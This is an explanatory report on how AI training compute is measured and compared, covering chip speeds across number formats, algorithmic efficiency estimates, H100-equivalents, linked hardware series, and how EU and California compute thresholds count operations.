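If Grok 4 trained entirely in 8 bits, number formats and tensor cores contributed a factor of 30, and growth without them would be 3.9× a year. For GPT-6 Astra in 16 bits, they contributed a factor of about 28, and growth without them would be 3.7× a year instead of 4.6×.

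### Do larger samples give the same split?

Epoch AI split the growth the same way for models released from 2018 onward that were among the ten largest at the time. It fitted a separate trend to each factor.

| Factor | AlexNet to Grok 4 | Share | Frontier models since 2018 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.66× a year | 31% | 1.41× a year | 27% |
| Number of chips | 2.33× a year | 52% | 1.69× a year | 40% |
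| Run length | 1.26× a year | 14% | 1.53× a year | 33% |

Growth in the number of chips is the largest cause in both cases, but it matters less in the later period. Much of the difference is because AlexNet used only 2 GPUs, so the early rise to 800 was more than fourfold a year. From 800 to the 100,000 assumed for Grok 4, chip counts grew about 1.7× a year, in line with Epoch AI's trend.

That growth was also uneven. Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, compares the same 800 GPUs with the 16,384 that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, an increase that works out to about 1.5× a year. Clusters then grew from 16,384 to 100,000 GPUs in about a year.

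The estimated growth rate of chip speed also depends on the starting date. When Epoch AI starts its fit in 2017 instead of 2018, the estimate is 1.6× a year instead of 1.4×, probably because the earlier start includes more of the switch to tensor cores.

Utilisation is hard to treat as a trend. Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and found a rise of about 1.1× a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.0× to 1.2×. At that rate, AlexNet's 31 percent utilisation would have passed 100 percent by 2025. Epoch AI left utilisation out of its breakdown.

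### How long can runs get?

Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs for frontier language models has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. If a model is due on a fixed date, a longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and methods, which limits how long a run can usefully be.

Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms make each operation 3 times as useful every year and that chips offer 1.35 times as much speed per dollar. Together they improve results 4.05-fold a year. A run that starts L years before the deadline then achieves:

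useful work ∝ L × 4.05^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. Epoch's 90 percent interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms improved twofold a year, the best length would be about 12 months, and if they improved sixfold, it would be less than 6 months.

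If Epoch AI's trend continues, run lengths will reach this limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029. Total compute would then grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster.

### Hardware or spending?

The split above counts the whole 630-fold gain in chip speed as hardware progress, but part of that gain came from buying more expensive chips. A GTX 580 cost about $500 and an H100 about $26,000, or 52 times as much, so speed per dollar rose only 12-fold.

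| Cause | Factor | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| More speed per dollar | 12× | 12% |
| More money spent on chips | 2.6 million× | 71% |
| Longer run | 19× | 14% |
| Higher utilisation | 1.8× | 3% |

In this version, better hardware accounts for an eighth of the growth instead of nearly a third. Spending on chips rose from $1,000 to about $2.6 billion, excluding servers and networking and without adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

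Both splits are correct, but the first measures what engineers got out of a single chip, and the second measures what a laboratory got for its budget. Hardware's share is also lower in the second split because it starts from a cheap gaming card. If it started from a data-centre card of the time, hardware's share would be about a fifth.

### AlexNet on one H100

The growth in record runs shows how much more computing developers now use. It is just as useful to ask how little the old result would take today. If an H100 reached 33 percent of its 16-bit peak, AlexNet's original operations would take:

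(4.7 × 10^17) ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.33) ≈ 1,440 seconds, or 24 minutes

Krizhevsky and colleagues took five to six days to train AlexNet on two GPUs. The same training would take about 24 minutes on an H100 and cost 80 cents at about $2 an hour, the rental price in Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If the H100 used 32-bit numbers on its general-purpose cores instead, the training would take about six hours.

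Twenty-four minutes is probably optimistic. Training AlexNet takes 90 passes through 1.2 million images, so the rest of the computer would have to load and prepare 75,000 images a second for the chip. Each of the 840,000 weight updates would have to finish in about 1.7 milliseconds. At the 3 percent utilisation DanNet reached in 2011, training would take more than four hours.

### The same accuracy with fewer operations

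Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much less compute later image networks need to match AlexNet's accuracy. They trained published networks, mostly in open-source versions, on ImageNet and counted the training operations each one needed to match their own copy of AlexNet. The target was the correct label among a network's five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the images.

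By 2019, the best network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. That is a halving every 16 months. The gain has two parts, fewer passes through the images and fewer operations per pass:

| Network | Total saving | Saving from fewer passes | Saving from fewer operations per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3× | 11× | 0.38× |
| MobileNet v1 | 11× | 8.2× | 1.35× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21× | 3.8× | 5.5× |
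| ShuffleNet v2 | 25× | 4.5× | 5.5× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44× | 22× | 2.0× |

GoogLeNet does more than twice as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet, but it learns so much faster that it needs less computation in total to reach the target accuracy. EfficientNet-b0 reaches it after four passes through the training data. Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas for the gains, including batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a convenient range, and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. They did not measure how much each idea contributed.

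The 44× figure is sensitive to training choices. AlexNet reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would be 30×. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, mattered even more. With the usual schedule, many of the newer networks reached the target on exactly pass 31, just after a sudden tenfold cut in the rate. Lowering the rate smoothly instead often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy.

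Other choices have the opposite effect. AlexNet's developers tuned it for roughly this level of accuracy, while the newer networks' developers were aiming for higher accuracy. Hernandez and Brown did little tuning, so the newer networks could probably reach AlexNet's accuracy with even less compute.

At the same 33 percent utilisation, a 44-fold saving in operations would cut the H100's time from 24 minutes to 33 seconds. That is about 29,000 times less chip time than the 264 chip-hours AlexNet needed in 2012 for the same accuracy. The real saving would probably be smaller, because fewer operations do not always take proportionally less time. ShuffleNet, for example, saves operations by replacing dense layers with sparser ones, but tensor cores are most efficient on large dense matrices.

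### Why count operations and not dollars?

Hernandez and Brown counted operations to isolate the effect of better algorithms. Training time and cost also depend on the chip, how well the program uses it and what cloud companies charge.

In a contest called DAWNBench, entrants competed to train a network to 92.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet as cheaply as possible. Less than a year after the contest was announced, the cost had fallen from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The number of operations needed to reach the same accuracy fell only tenfold over four years, so most of the fall in cost must have come from something other than a reduction in arithmetic.

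Counting operations leaves out any gain from shorter number formats or better use of the chip. This is an advantage when comparing hardware generations. Someone who measured algorithmic progress in hours on the newest chip, then multiplied it by the growth in chip speed, would count the gain from tensor cores twice.

OpenAI presented the result as evidence that algorithms had improved more than hardware, because Moore's law would have cut costs only 11-fold over the same period. That conclusion depends on how the hardware gain is measured. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 is about 10 times as fast as AlexNet's card on 32-bit numbers, close to the Moore's law figure. With 16-bit numbers and tensor cores it is 76 times as fast, which is more than the 44-fold gain from algorithms. Both figures are speeds per chip, and the V100 cost far more than a gaming card like AlexNet's, so the gains per dollar were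 smaller.

### Algorithms for other tasks

The rate for image recognition does not carry over to everything else. Hernandez and Brown made rougher estimates for a few other tasks:

| Earlier system | Later system | Task | Saving in operations | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | EfficientNet | Images, higher accuracy | 10× | 4 years |
| Seq2Seq | Transformer | Translation | 61× | 3 years |
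| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Go | 8× | 1 year |

The compute needed to match ResNet's performance halved every 17 months, almost the same rate as for AlexNet. In translation, the compute needed halved about every six months. The figure for Go comes from one laboratory improving its own system over a short period, so it is weak evidence of a long-term rate.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues could not retrain all the language models, so they relied on the fitted curves to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs.

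Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where these gains came from. By their reading, the earlier estimate implies a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations in small models and added others from the literature, but could explain less than a factor of 100. Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with transformers. This change helps more in larger training runs. By extrapolating to large runs, they could account for a factor of about 6,900.

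A little algebra shows why scale matters. Suppose a model's error falls as a power of training compute, with exponent a for the old design and b for the new one:

old design: error = A × C^(−a)

new design: error = B × C^(−b)

Setting the two errors equal gives the compute the old design would need to match a new model trained with C operations. Dividing that by C gives the efficiency gain:

gain = (A ÷ B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

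If the exponents are equal, the last term is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is 20 percent larger than a, the gain grows by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, for every tenfold increase in compute. Bhatia puts the rise in training compute from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra at more than 50 million-fold. Over that range, the same change of design would become about 35 times more valuable without anyone improving it further. (The 20 percent is only an illustration.)

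So part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may come from a few old ideas that give larger gains on larger machines. A developer with a small budget would have seen much less progress.

### Can the gains be multiplied together?

Many writers combine the two trends into "effective compute", the growth in operations multiplied by the gain in what each operation achieves. For 2012 to 2018, Hernandez and Brown multiplied OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise in training compute by the 25-fold gain of ShuffleNet v2, the most efficient network they had for 2018, and got a 7.5-million-fold increase. They called this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

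The estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold is less reliable than it looks. It multiplies a 300,000-fold rise in training compute by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The first figure depends on AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's present estimate for that system reduces the rise to 1,400-fold, and the growth in effective compute to 35,000-fold. The second figure comes from recognising photographs at AlexNet's level, and there is no particular reason a Go program should have gained the same amount.

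Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low, because it leaves out the ideas that made a new capability possible. They suggest that simply enlarging an older game-playing network until it matched AlphaGo might have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. That may well be true, but nobody has run the experiment. The argument, taken far enough, leads to comparisons with brute-force search and, as they admit, to astronomical numbers without much meaning.

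Over the whole period from AlexNet to Grok 4, the choice of algorithmic rate overwhelms everything else:

| Assumed rate of algorithmic progress | Gain over 12.8 years | Growth in effective compute | Algorithms' share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months (images) | 760× | 8 × 10^11 | 24% |
| Doubling every 14 months (language, slow end) | 2,000× | 2 × 10^12 | 27% |
| 3× a year (Epoch AI's central figure) | 1.2 million× | 1.3 × 10^15 | 40% |
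| Doubling every 5 months (language, fast end) | 1.7 billion× | 1.8 × 10^18 | 51% |

Better algorithms could account for between a quarter and half of the total. The highest estimate of effective compute is about two million times the lowest, while the operation count is probably right to within a factor of ten.

OpenAI compares adjusting compute for better algorithms to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a given amount of compute could do more in 2019 than in 2012. The comparison is imperfect because a price index uses an agreed basket of goods, whereas algorithms improve at a different rate for each task, and most of what GPT-6 Astra does has no 2012 baseline. Rates vary widely even for recent tasks. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the level chosen, though those figures also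 reflect cheaper hardware and changes in profit margins.

The algorithmic factor also depends partly on the amount of hardware, because if gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, some of them exist only because of the extra chips. Finding better algorithms takes chips too. EfficientNet came partly from an automated search through many candidate networks, and Hernandez and Brown's count leaves out the compute used for that search. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

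Inferring compute from benchmark scores also confuses efficiency with training compute. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The model's efficiency raised its scores above what its compute would predict, so the estimate was too high.

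Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, make it even harder to separate the contributions of hardware, spending and algorithms. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, its index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Some of the difference comes from the extra operations reasoning models use for every answer, but anyone who looked only at training compute would attribute all of it to better algorithms.

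## Which units and methods make a fair comparison?

A fair comparison holds constant everything except what is being measured. Measuring how much faster chips have become at the same arithmetic requires keeping the number format constant. A laboratory choosing its next chips should let the format vary, because it can train in whichever one works best. Epoch AI's growth rates differ from those of Del Sozzo and colleagues largely because the two analyses treated number formats differently.

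| Unit | What it holds fixed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in a training run | The definition of an operation, whatever the chip | Treats a 4-bit and a 32-bit operation as equal, and leaves out time and cost |
| Speed in one format | Number length | Old chips may lack the format, and makers may neglect it on new ones |
| Highest speed in any format | Nothing except the chip | Includes formats that nobody trains in yet |
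| Bit-weighted speed (TPP) | Bits processed per second | Assumes that an operation on half the bits is worth half as much |
| H100-equivalents | 8-bit speed, relative to one chip | Old chips have no 8-bit mode, and memory doesn't count |
| Time to train a fixed model to a fixed accuracy | The result | The model soon becomes too small for new chips |
| Dollars | The budget | Depends on whose price, and still needs a measure of speed |

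Counting operations requires a convention, and the usual one counts a multiply-add as two. *Unit 1.5.3 Counting flops*, a lesson in a University of Texas at Austin programming course, suggests marketing as a reason.

### Five chips in five units

The next table covers Nvidia chips from the GTX 580, which was used to train AlexNet, to the B300. Most of the speeds come from Epoch AI's hardware data, which now cover more than 180 chips. The B300's 8-bit and 4-bit speeds come from Del Sozzo and colleagues. The first three rows give dense peak speeds in trillions of operations per second. If a chip doesn't support a row's number format, the table gives its speed in the fastest format with more bits, so the GTX 580 has the same speed in all three rows.

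| Unit | GTX 580 (2010) | P100 (2016) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) | Total rise | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed, general-purpose cores | 1.58 | 11 | 19 | 67 | 80 | 51× | 30% |
| 16-bit speed | 1.58 | 21 | 310 | 990 | 2,500 | 1,600× | 65% |
| Speed in the fastest floating-point format | 1.58 | 21 | 310 | 1,980 | 14,000 | 8,900× | 85% |
| Bit-weighted speed (TPP) | 51 | 340 | 5,000 | 16,000 | 56,000 | 1,100× | 61% |
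| H100-equivalents | 0.0008 | 0.011 | 0.32 | 1 | 2.3 | 2,800× | 71% |

The total rise in the third row is 175 times as large as in the first, although the chips are the same. Dividing by price lowers the growth again, to the 22 percent a year found earlier for 16-bit speed per dollar between the GTX 580 and the GB300.

Which unit shows the largest gain depends on which number formats the manufacturer added between the two chips. From the P100 to the A100, H100-equivalents rise the most, at 29×, compared with about 15× for 16-bit speed, because the A100 has an 8-bit mode and the P100 has none. From the H100 to the B300, H100-equivalents rise only 2.3×, less than 16-bit speed, while speed in the fastest format rises 7×. Readers therefore can't correct a chart by assuming that a certain unit always gives high figures.

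### Why measure supercomputers in 16 bits?

Pilz and colleagues faced this choice when they collected data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Over those years, developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training and began to move to 8-bit. Using each machine's highest speed in any of the three formats would have made machines with 8-bit modes in the early 2020s look more powerful than they were in practice, because few developers trained in 8 bits then. A forecast based on the trend in those speeds would also assume that formats will keep getting shorter.

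They therefore used dense 16-bit speed, which they had for 92 percent of the machines in their analysis. They admit that this misses what companies gained by moving to 8 bits. To measure growth, they fitted trends to the 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest when they started running. Total speed grew 2.5× a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.4× to 2.7×. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6× a year.

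Speed per chip in the biggest machines grew faster than Epoch AI's trend of 1.38× a year for 16-bit chips in general. Pilz and colleagues think this is because those machines use the best chips on sale, while the general trend includes average ones.

They also repeated the analysis with the highest speed in any format:

| Growth per year | 16-bit speed | Highest speed in 8, 16 or 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
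| Total speed | 2.54× | 2.55× |
| Number of chips | 1.60× | 1.46× |
| Speed per chip | 1.60× | 1.77× |
| Speed per dollar | 1.36× | 1.51× |
| Speed per watt | 1.34× | 1.51× |
| Total speed, company-owned machines only | 2.69× | 3.00× |

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the two measures are mostly consistent. For total speed, the measures agree almost perfectly, though partly by luck. The number of chips in a machine doesn't depend on the number format, so the two columns can show different growth in chip numbers only because they cover different machines. Ranking by highest speed changes which machines make the top ten, and that change offsets the faster growth per chip.

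The other rows agree less well. Growth rates of 1.60× and 1.77× a year lead to results that differ by a factor of 1.8 after six years. For company-owned machines, total speed differs by a factor of 1.9 over the same period, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. The choice of 16 bits therefore matters little when measuring the growth of the largest machines, but more for claims about chips, prices or energy.

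The choice of number format also matters when comparing just two machines. The leader at the start of 2019 was Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 V100s. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips of the H100 generation. Colossus has about 7 times as many chips, and each is about 8 times as fast in 16 bits, so the whole machine is about 60 times as fast. The ratio is about 120 using each chip's fastest format, and about 30 using 32-bit speed on general-purpose cores.

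Publishing the number of chips lets readers check a system's stated speed. A footnote by Pilz and colleagues gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which would make Colossus only about six times as fast. But Summit's 27,648 V100s provide about a tenth of that speed, and the main text describes Colossus as more than 50 times as fast, so the footnote must contain an error.

### H100-equivalents

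Few readers have any feeling for 10^20 operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of how many AI chips companies have sold, therefore converts every chip into H100s:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's dense 8-bit speed ÷ H100's dense 8-bit speed)

Google's TPU v7 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI counts a million of them as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It compares 8-bit operations because it understands that the major laboratories now train in 8-bit formats and that developers widely use these formats to run finished models.

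H100-equivalents work well for adding up different chips from the same few years. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei sold about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. About 200,000 were the older 910B, each worth about a third of an H100, and 600,000 were the newer 910C, each worth nearly four-fifths. Together they come to about 530,000 H100-equivalents, which is more informative than the chip count.

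The conversion is only as accurate as the specifications it uses, though. Published 16-bit speeds for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion FLOP/s. For the 910C, You and colleagues found no published 8-bit speed, so they assumed it was about twice the 16-bit speed.

Epoch AI argues that the choice of 8 bits rarely affects the comparison, because halving the bits per number usually doubles the speed on every chip. The B300 is an exception. Its 4-bit mode is unusually fast, so it is worth 2.3 H100s at 8 bits but 3.5 by TPP. The unit also leaves out memory, so it undervalues chips like Nvidia's H20 for inference.

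For 2011 hardware, the conversion depends heavily on the number format. You et al. compare chips by their highest speed at 8 bits or more. By that rule, an H100 is worth about 1,250 GTX 580s, which have no 8-bit mode. It is worth 630 if the H100 uses 16-bit numbers, and 42 if both chips use 32-bit numbers on their general-purpose cores. Saying that AlexNet trained on 0.0016 H100-equivalents would therefore be falsely precise, since a defensible conversion could make that number 30 times larger. Epoch AI doesn't apply the unit to 2011 hardware, because its sales data start in 2022.

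### Time to train a fixed model

The speed units described so far all rely on peak figures. An alternative is to time a fixed task, such as training a certain network to a certain accuracy. The time reflects the chip's utilisation, its memory and the links between chips. It also reflects the effect of rounding, so the comparison needs no conversion factor between number formats. If a 4-bit mode made each training step three times as fast, but the network needed 1.6 times as many steps to reach the target, training would be only about 1.9 times as fast.

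DAWNBench, the contest described earlier, let entrants change the neural network and the training method, so its results show how cheaply the task could be done but don't isolate the effect of hardware. MLPerf, an industry benchmark that began in 2018, has a "closed" division in which all entrants train the same model, so differences between entries come mostly from the chips, the networks connecting them, and the software. Software improves between rounds, so the same chip can train the model faster a year later.

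Neither benchmark covers the GPUs used to train AlexNet. Del Sozzo and colleagues used peak speeds partly because no benchmark covers GPUs from the whole period between 2007 and 2025. Peak speeds also let them study arithmetic and memory separately, whereas a single training time combines them. Pilz and colleagues decided against using MLPerf to measure trends because companies choose whether to submit results, which leaves too little data. Voluntary results probably also make the hardware look better than it is, since a company has little reason to publish a bad time.

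A fixed task also eventually stops being a useful test. AlexNet, for example, is probably too small to use an H100 fully. Benchmarks need larger tasks as chips improve, and results from before and after each change of task are not directly comparable.

### Linking one generation to the next

Statisticians repair this kind of break by linking. In a year when both the old and the new hardware are in use, they run the same job on both and take the ratio of speeds. For the next step they can use a different job, as long as both chips in that step run it. Multiplying the ratios gives the total change:

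speed of C ÷ speed of A = (speed of B ÷ speed of A on job 1) × (speed of C ÷ speed of B on job 2)

The comparison does not require running a workload from one decade on a chip from another, such as fitting a language model in the GTX 580's memory or training AlexNet on the B300.

Measurements of one job on each neighbouring pair of chips would be the best input. Peak speeds can show how the method works if both chips in each step use the same format, chosen to match how developers trained at the time. For the five chips in the earlier table, that means 32 bits for the first step, 16 bits for the next two and 8 bits for the last:

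| Step | Shared format | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 to P100 | FP32 | 7.0× |
| P100 to A100 | FP16 | 15× |
| A100 to H100 | FP16 | 3.2× |
| H100 to B300 | FP8 | 2.3× |
| GTX 580 to B300 | linked | about 750× |

The linked series grows 57 percent a year, well below the 85 percent from using each chip's fastest format, because it leaves out every gain from switching to a shorter format on the same chip. Those gains were 1.9× on the P100 (32 to 16 bits), 2× on the H100 (16 to 8 bits) and 3.1× on the B300 (8 to 4 bits). Multiplied together, they make a factor of 12, which is the whole difference between 750× and 8,900×. The series does include the gain from tensor cores, because the P100 and A100 both do 16-bit arithmetic and the A100 does it much faster.

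Whether to leave out all the gains from number formats depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. Sixteen-bit training gives about the same accuracy as 32-bit training, so it makes sense to include the first 1.9× when measuring progress in training, which raises the total to about 1,400×. Including the full gain from 4-bit numbers is harder to justify, because 4-bit operations appear to be worth noticeably less.

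The choice of job affects the result far more than the arithmetic used to link the steps. If the second step used 32-bit speed on general-purpose cores, its ratio would drop from 15× to 1.7×, and the total would fall below 90×. That link would suit deep learning poorly, because hardly anyone bought an A100 to train large models that way.

Peak speeds can mislead even when the number format is the same. The GTX 680 of 2012 has about twice the peak speed of the GTX 580, but the working speeds that Coates and colleagues reported for the two cards give a ratio between 1 and 1.25.

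Errors in the links also multiply. If each of four links were 20 percent too high, the total would be about twice the correct value. A series should therefore have as few links as the available jobs allow, and each link should be based on several jobs when possible.

### How do laws count operations?

A law that regulates models by their training compute has to specify a unit. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities on a par with the most advanced ones if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. It then treats the model as having "systemic risk", and the developer has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate models below it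 as having systemic risk.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines require developers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision" (European Commission, 2025). An operation on 4-bit numbers therefore adds as much to the total as one on 32-bit numbers, as it does in Epoch AI's database.

Developers can use either the hardware method or the counting method, and their estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent. OpenAI, estimating as an outsider, aimed only for a factor of two or three, but a developer has its own records and can reasonably be held to a much stricter standard. Even with a 30 percent margin, a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25.

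Precision also matters in the hardware method, which requires a peak speed, because the Commission doesn't specify the number format for that speed. The choice of format doesn't affect the result if the developer measures utilisation against the same peak. But a developer that assumes a typical utilisation can easily be wrong by a factor of two, as the DeepSeek-V3 example showed.

One of the Commission's own examples shows how much utilisation matters. The company behind an image generator reported 200,000 hours on A100s. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50 percent utilisation:

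200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

This estimate is just above 10^23, the level at which the Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose. At 40 percent utilisation, which is also typical for large runs, the estimate would be 8.6 × 10^22, just below that level.

American laws have used a higher number. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 adopted the same number and wording. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models" above that level. The total includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes.

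Without the words "integer or" in the definition, a developer could train in INT8 and report no floating-point operations for that work. The definition doesn't settle whether a multiply-add is one operation or two, but the Commission's guidelines do so indirectly by offering the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, which counts it as two.

### Which operations belong to the training run?

Published charts mostly count the final training run, but legal counts include more. The Commission includes the computing a developer uses to generate private training data, even data it later throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples with a model and trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts.

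For AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI's high estimate therefore seems closer to what the Commission would want than Epoch AI's low one. A total calculated for legal purposes for a recent model is not directly comparable with the usual figure for AlexNet.

The Commission also lists what developers may leave out, including safety tests, exploratory research, data that anyone can download and the repetition of forward-pass calculations to save memory. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that some exclusions of this kind invite developers to game the rules. They propose seven principles:

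- Count everything the developer spends on the way to the final system.
- Leave out the cost of open resources that others had already released.
- Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
- Accept reasonable estimates.
- Require itemised reports that others can audit.
- Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
- Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

Under the first principle, an operation counts if the hardware performs it, even if the model didn't strictly need it. Multiplications by zero therefore count if the chip carries them out. When a chip exploits sparsity to skip them, the skipped operations don't count, and the total should not include the doubled speed on the chip's specification sheet.

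Casper and colleagues would also count repeated forward-pass calculations, which can raise the total by a third. A run that needs 8 × 10^24 FLOP under the Commission's rules would need 1.07 × 10^25 under theirs, which is over the threshold. The Commission's rule is better for historical comparisons, because developers repeat calculations to cope with limited memory, and the repetition adds nothing to the model. The choice is less clear for enforcement, since the wider rule leaves less room for dispute but penalises developers for saving memory.

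Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a bigger gap. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that V3 partly learned from. They praised the Commission's draft guidelines for counting the compute used to train such teacher models. The July version lets developers leave that compute out, though it still counts the operations a teacher uses to generate private data.

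### What happens to a fixed threshold?

A fixed number of operations gets cheaper every year. At 40 percent of an H100's 16-bit peak, 10^25 FLOP would take about 7 million GPU-hours, which cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. If operations per dollar keep rising by 43 to 49 percent a year, the same run will cost around $2 million in five years. More developers will then be able to afford to cross a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and better algorithms will make models trained with that much compute more capable.

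Shorter number formats have a smaller effect on a raw count. If a 4-bit operation is worth 0.63 of a 16-bit one, a developer would need 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 4 bits to match a model trained with 10^25 operations in 16 bits. Counting all operations equally therefore slightly overstates the size of low-precision training.

Weighting operations by bit length, as the export rules for chips do, would create a worse problem, because the developer could drop far below the threshold by changing format. The 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 4 bits would count as only 4 × 10^24 in 16-bit terms. The Commission's rule is crude, but it errs in the safer direction. It is also easier to check, because outsiders can often estimate the number of operations, while developers usually don't report the format.

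SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a threshold in two units. A model had to use more than 10^26 operations, and according to the California State Assembly's analysis, those operations also had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. On the assumptions above, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million on H100s. If 8-bit training doubled the speed, they would cost $70 million and no longer meet the cost condition. A year of ordinary price declines would have nearly the same effect.

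Casper and colleagues recommend the opposite, that meeting either the cost threshold or the compute threshold should be enough. Developers can trade cost against compute. For instance, they can pay people to write training data, which costs a lot but takes no compute, or they can generate it with a model. Separate thresholds reduce what a developer gains from such a trade.

Experts disagree about whether compute thresholds should rise or fall. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the current one covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They note that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to cover every model with a given level of capability, but they prefer to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced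 models. One of their options is to keep the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. That would now put it at about 10^26 FLOP, since GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10^27.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, treat a compute threshold as only an initial filter, because some large models are harmless and some small ones are not. CERRE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, goes further and argues that the EU's threshold departs from the principle that laws should be neutral between technologies, and that it may soon be a poor guide to risk. Both criticisms apply to a fixed threshold in any unit, so a better way of counting would not answer them. Regular review would help more. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the EU threshold twice a year. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January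 2027, whether to update the state's definitions.

Erben and colleagues found no standard method for counting compute that works across different kinds of models. They suggest requiring developers to report estimates by both methods so that regulators can compare them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

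### A reporting rule

The question should determine the unit:

| Question | Unit |
|---|---|
| How much work went into training a model? | Operations, counted equally in every format |
| How much faster are chips at the same arithmetic? | Dense speed in one format |
| How much have chips improved for training since 2011? | A linked series, in the formats developers used at the time |
| How much training capacity does a company or country have now? | H100-equivalents |
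| How much can it do with finished models? | Memory speed alongside H100-equivalents |
| How much training does a budget buy? | Operations per dollar, at the price the buyer paid |
| Does a new system really train faster? | Time to train the same model to the same accuracy |

The table omits a chip's highest speed in any format because that figure is useful only to a buyer who knows the work will run in the chip's fastest format. Bit-weighted speed is useful for rules that must cover every chip on sale, but it is a poor measure of progress in training.

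A chart of chip speeds should show the number format wherever it changes, whether the speeds are dense or sparse, whether they are peak or measured, and whether a "chip" means one die or a package of two. If it shows speed per dollar, it should also give the kind of price used and the year in which the dollars are valued. A chart of training compute should show whether a multiply-add counts as two operations, whether the total includes the compute used for generating data and for earlier experiments, and how uncertain each estimate is.

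These details fit in a caption. For the second row of the table of five chips, it could read: "This row gives the dense peak 16-bit speed of each GPU, using tensor cores from 2020 onward. The GTX 580 has no 16-bit mode, so its figure is for 32-bit speed. The first chip is a gaming card, and the other four are data-centre chips."
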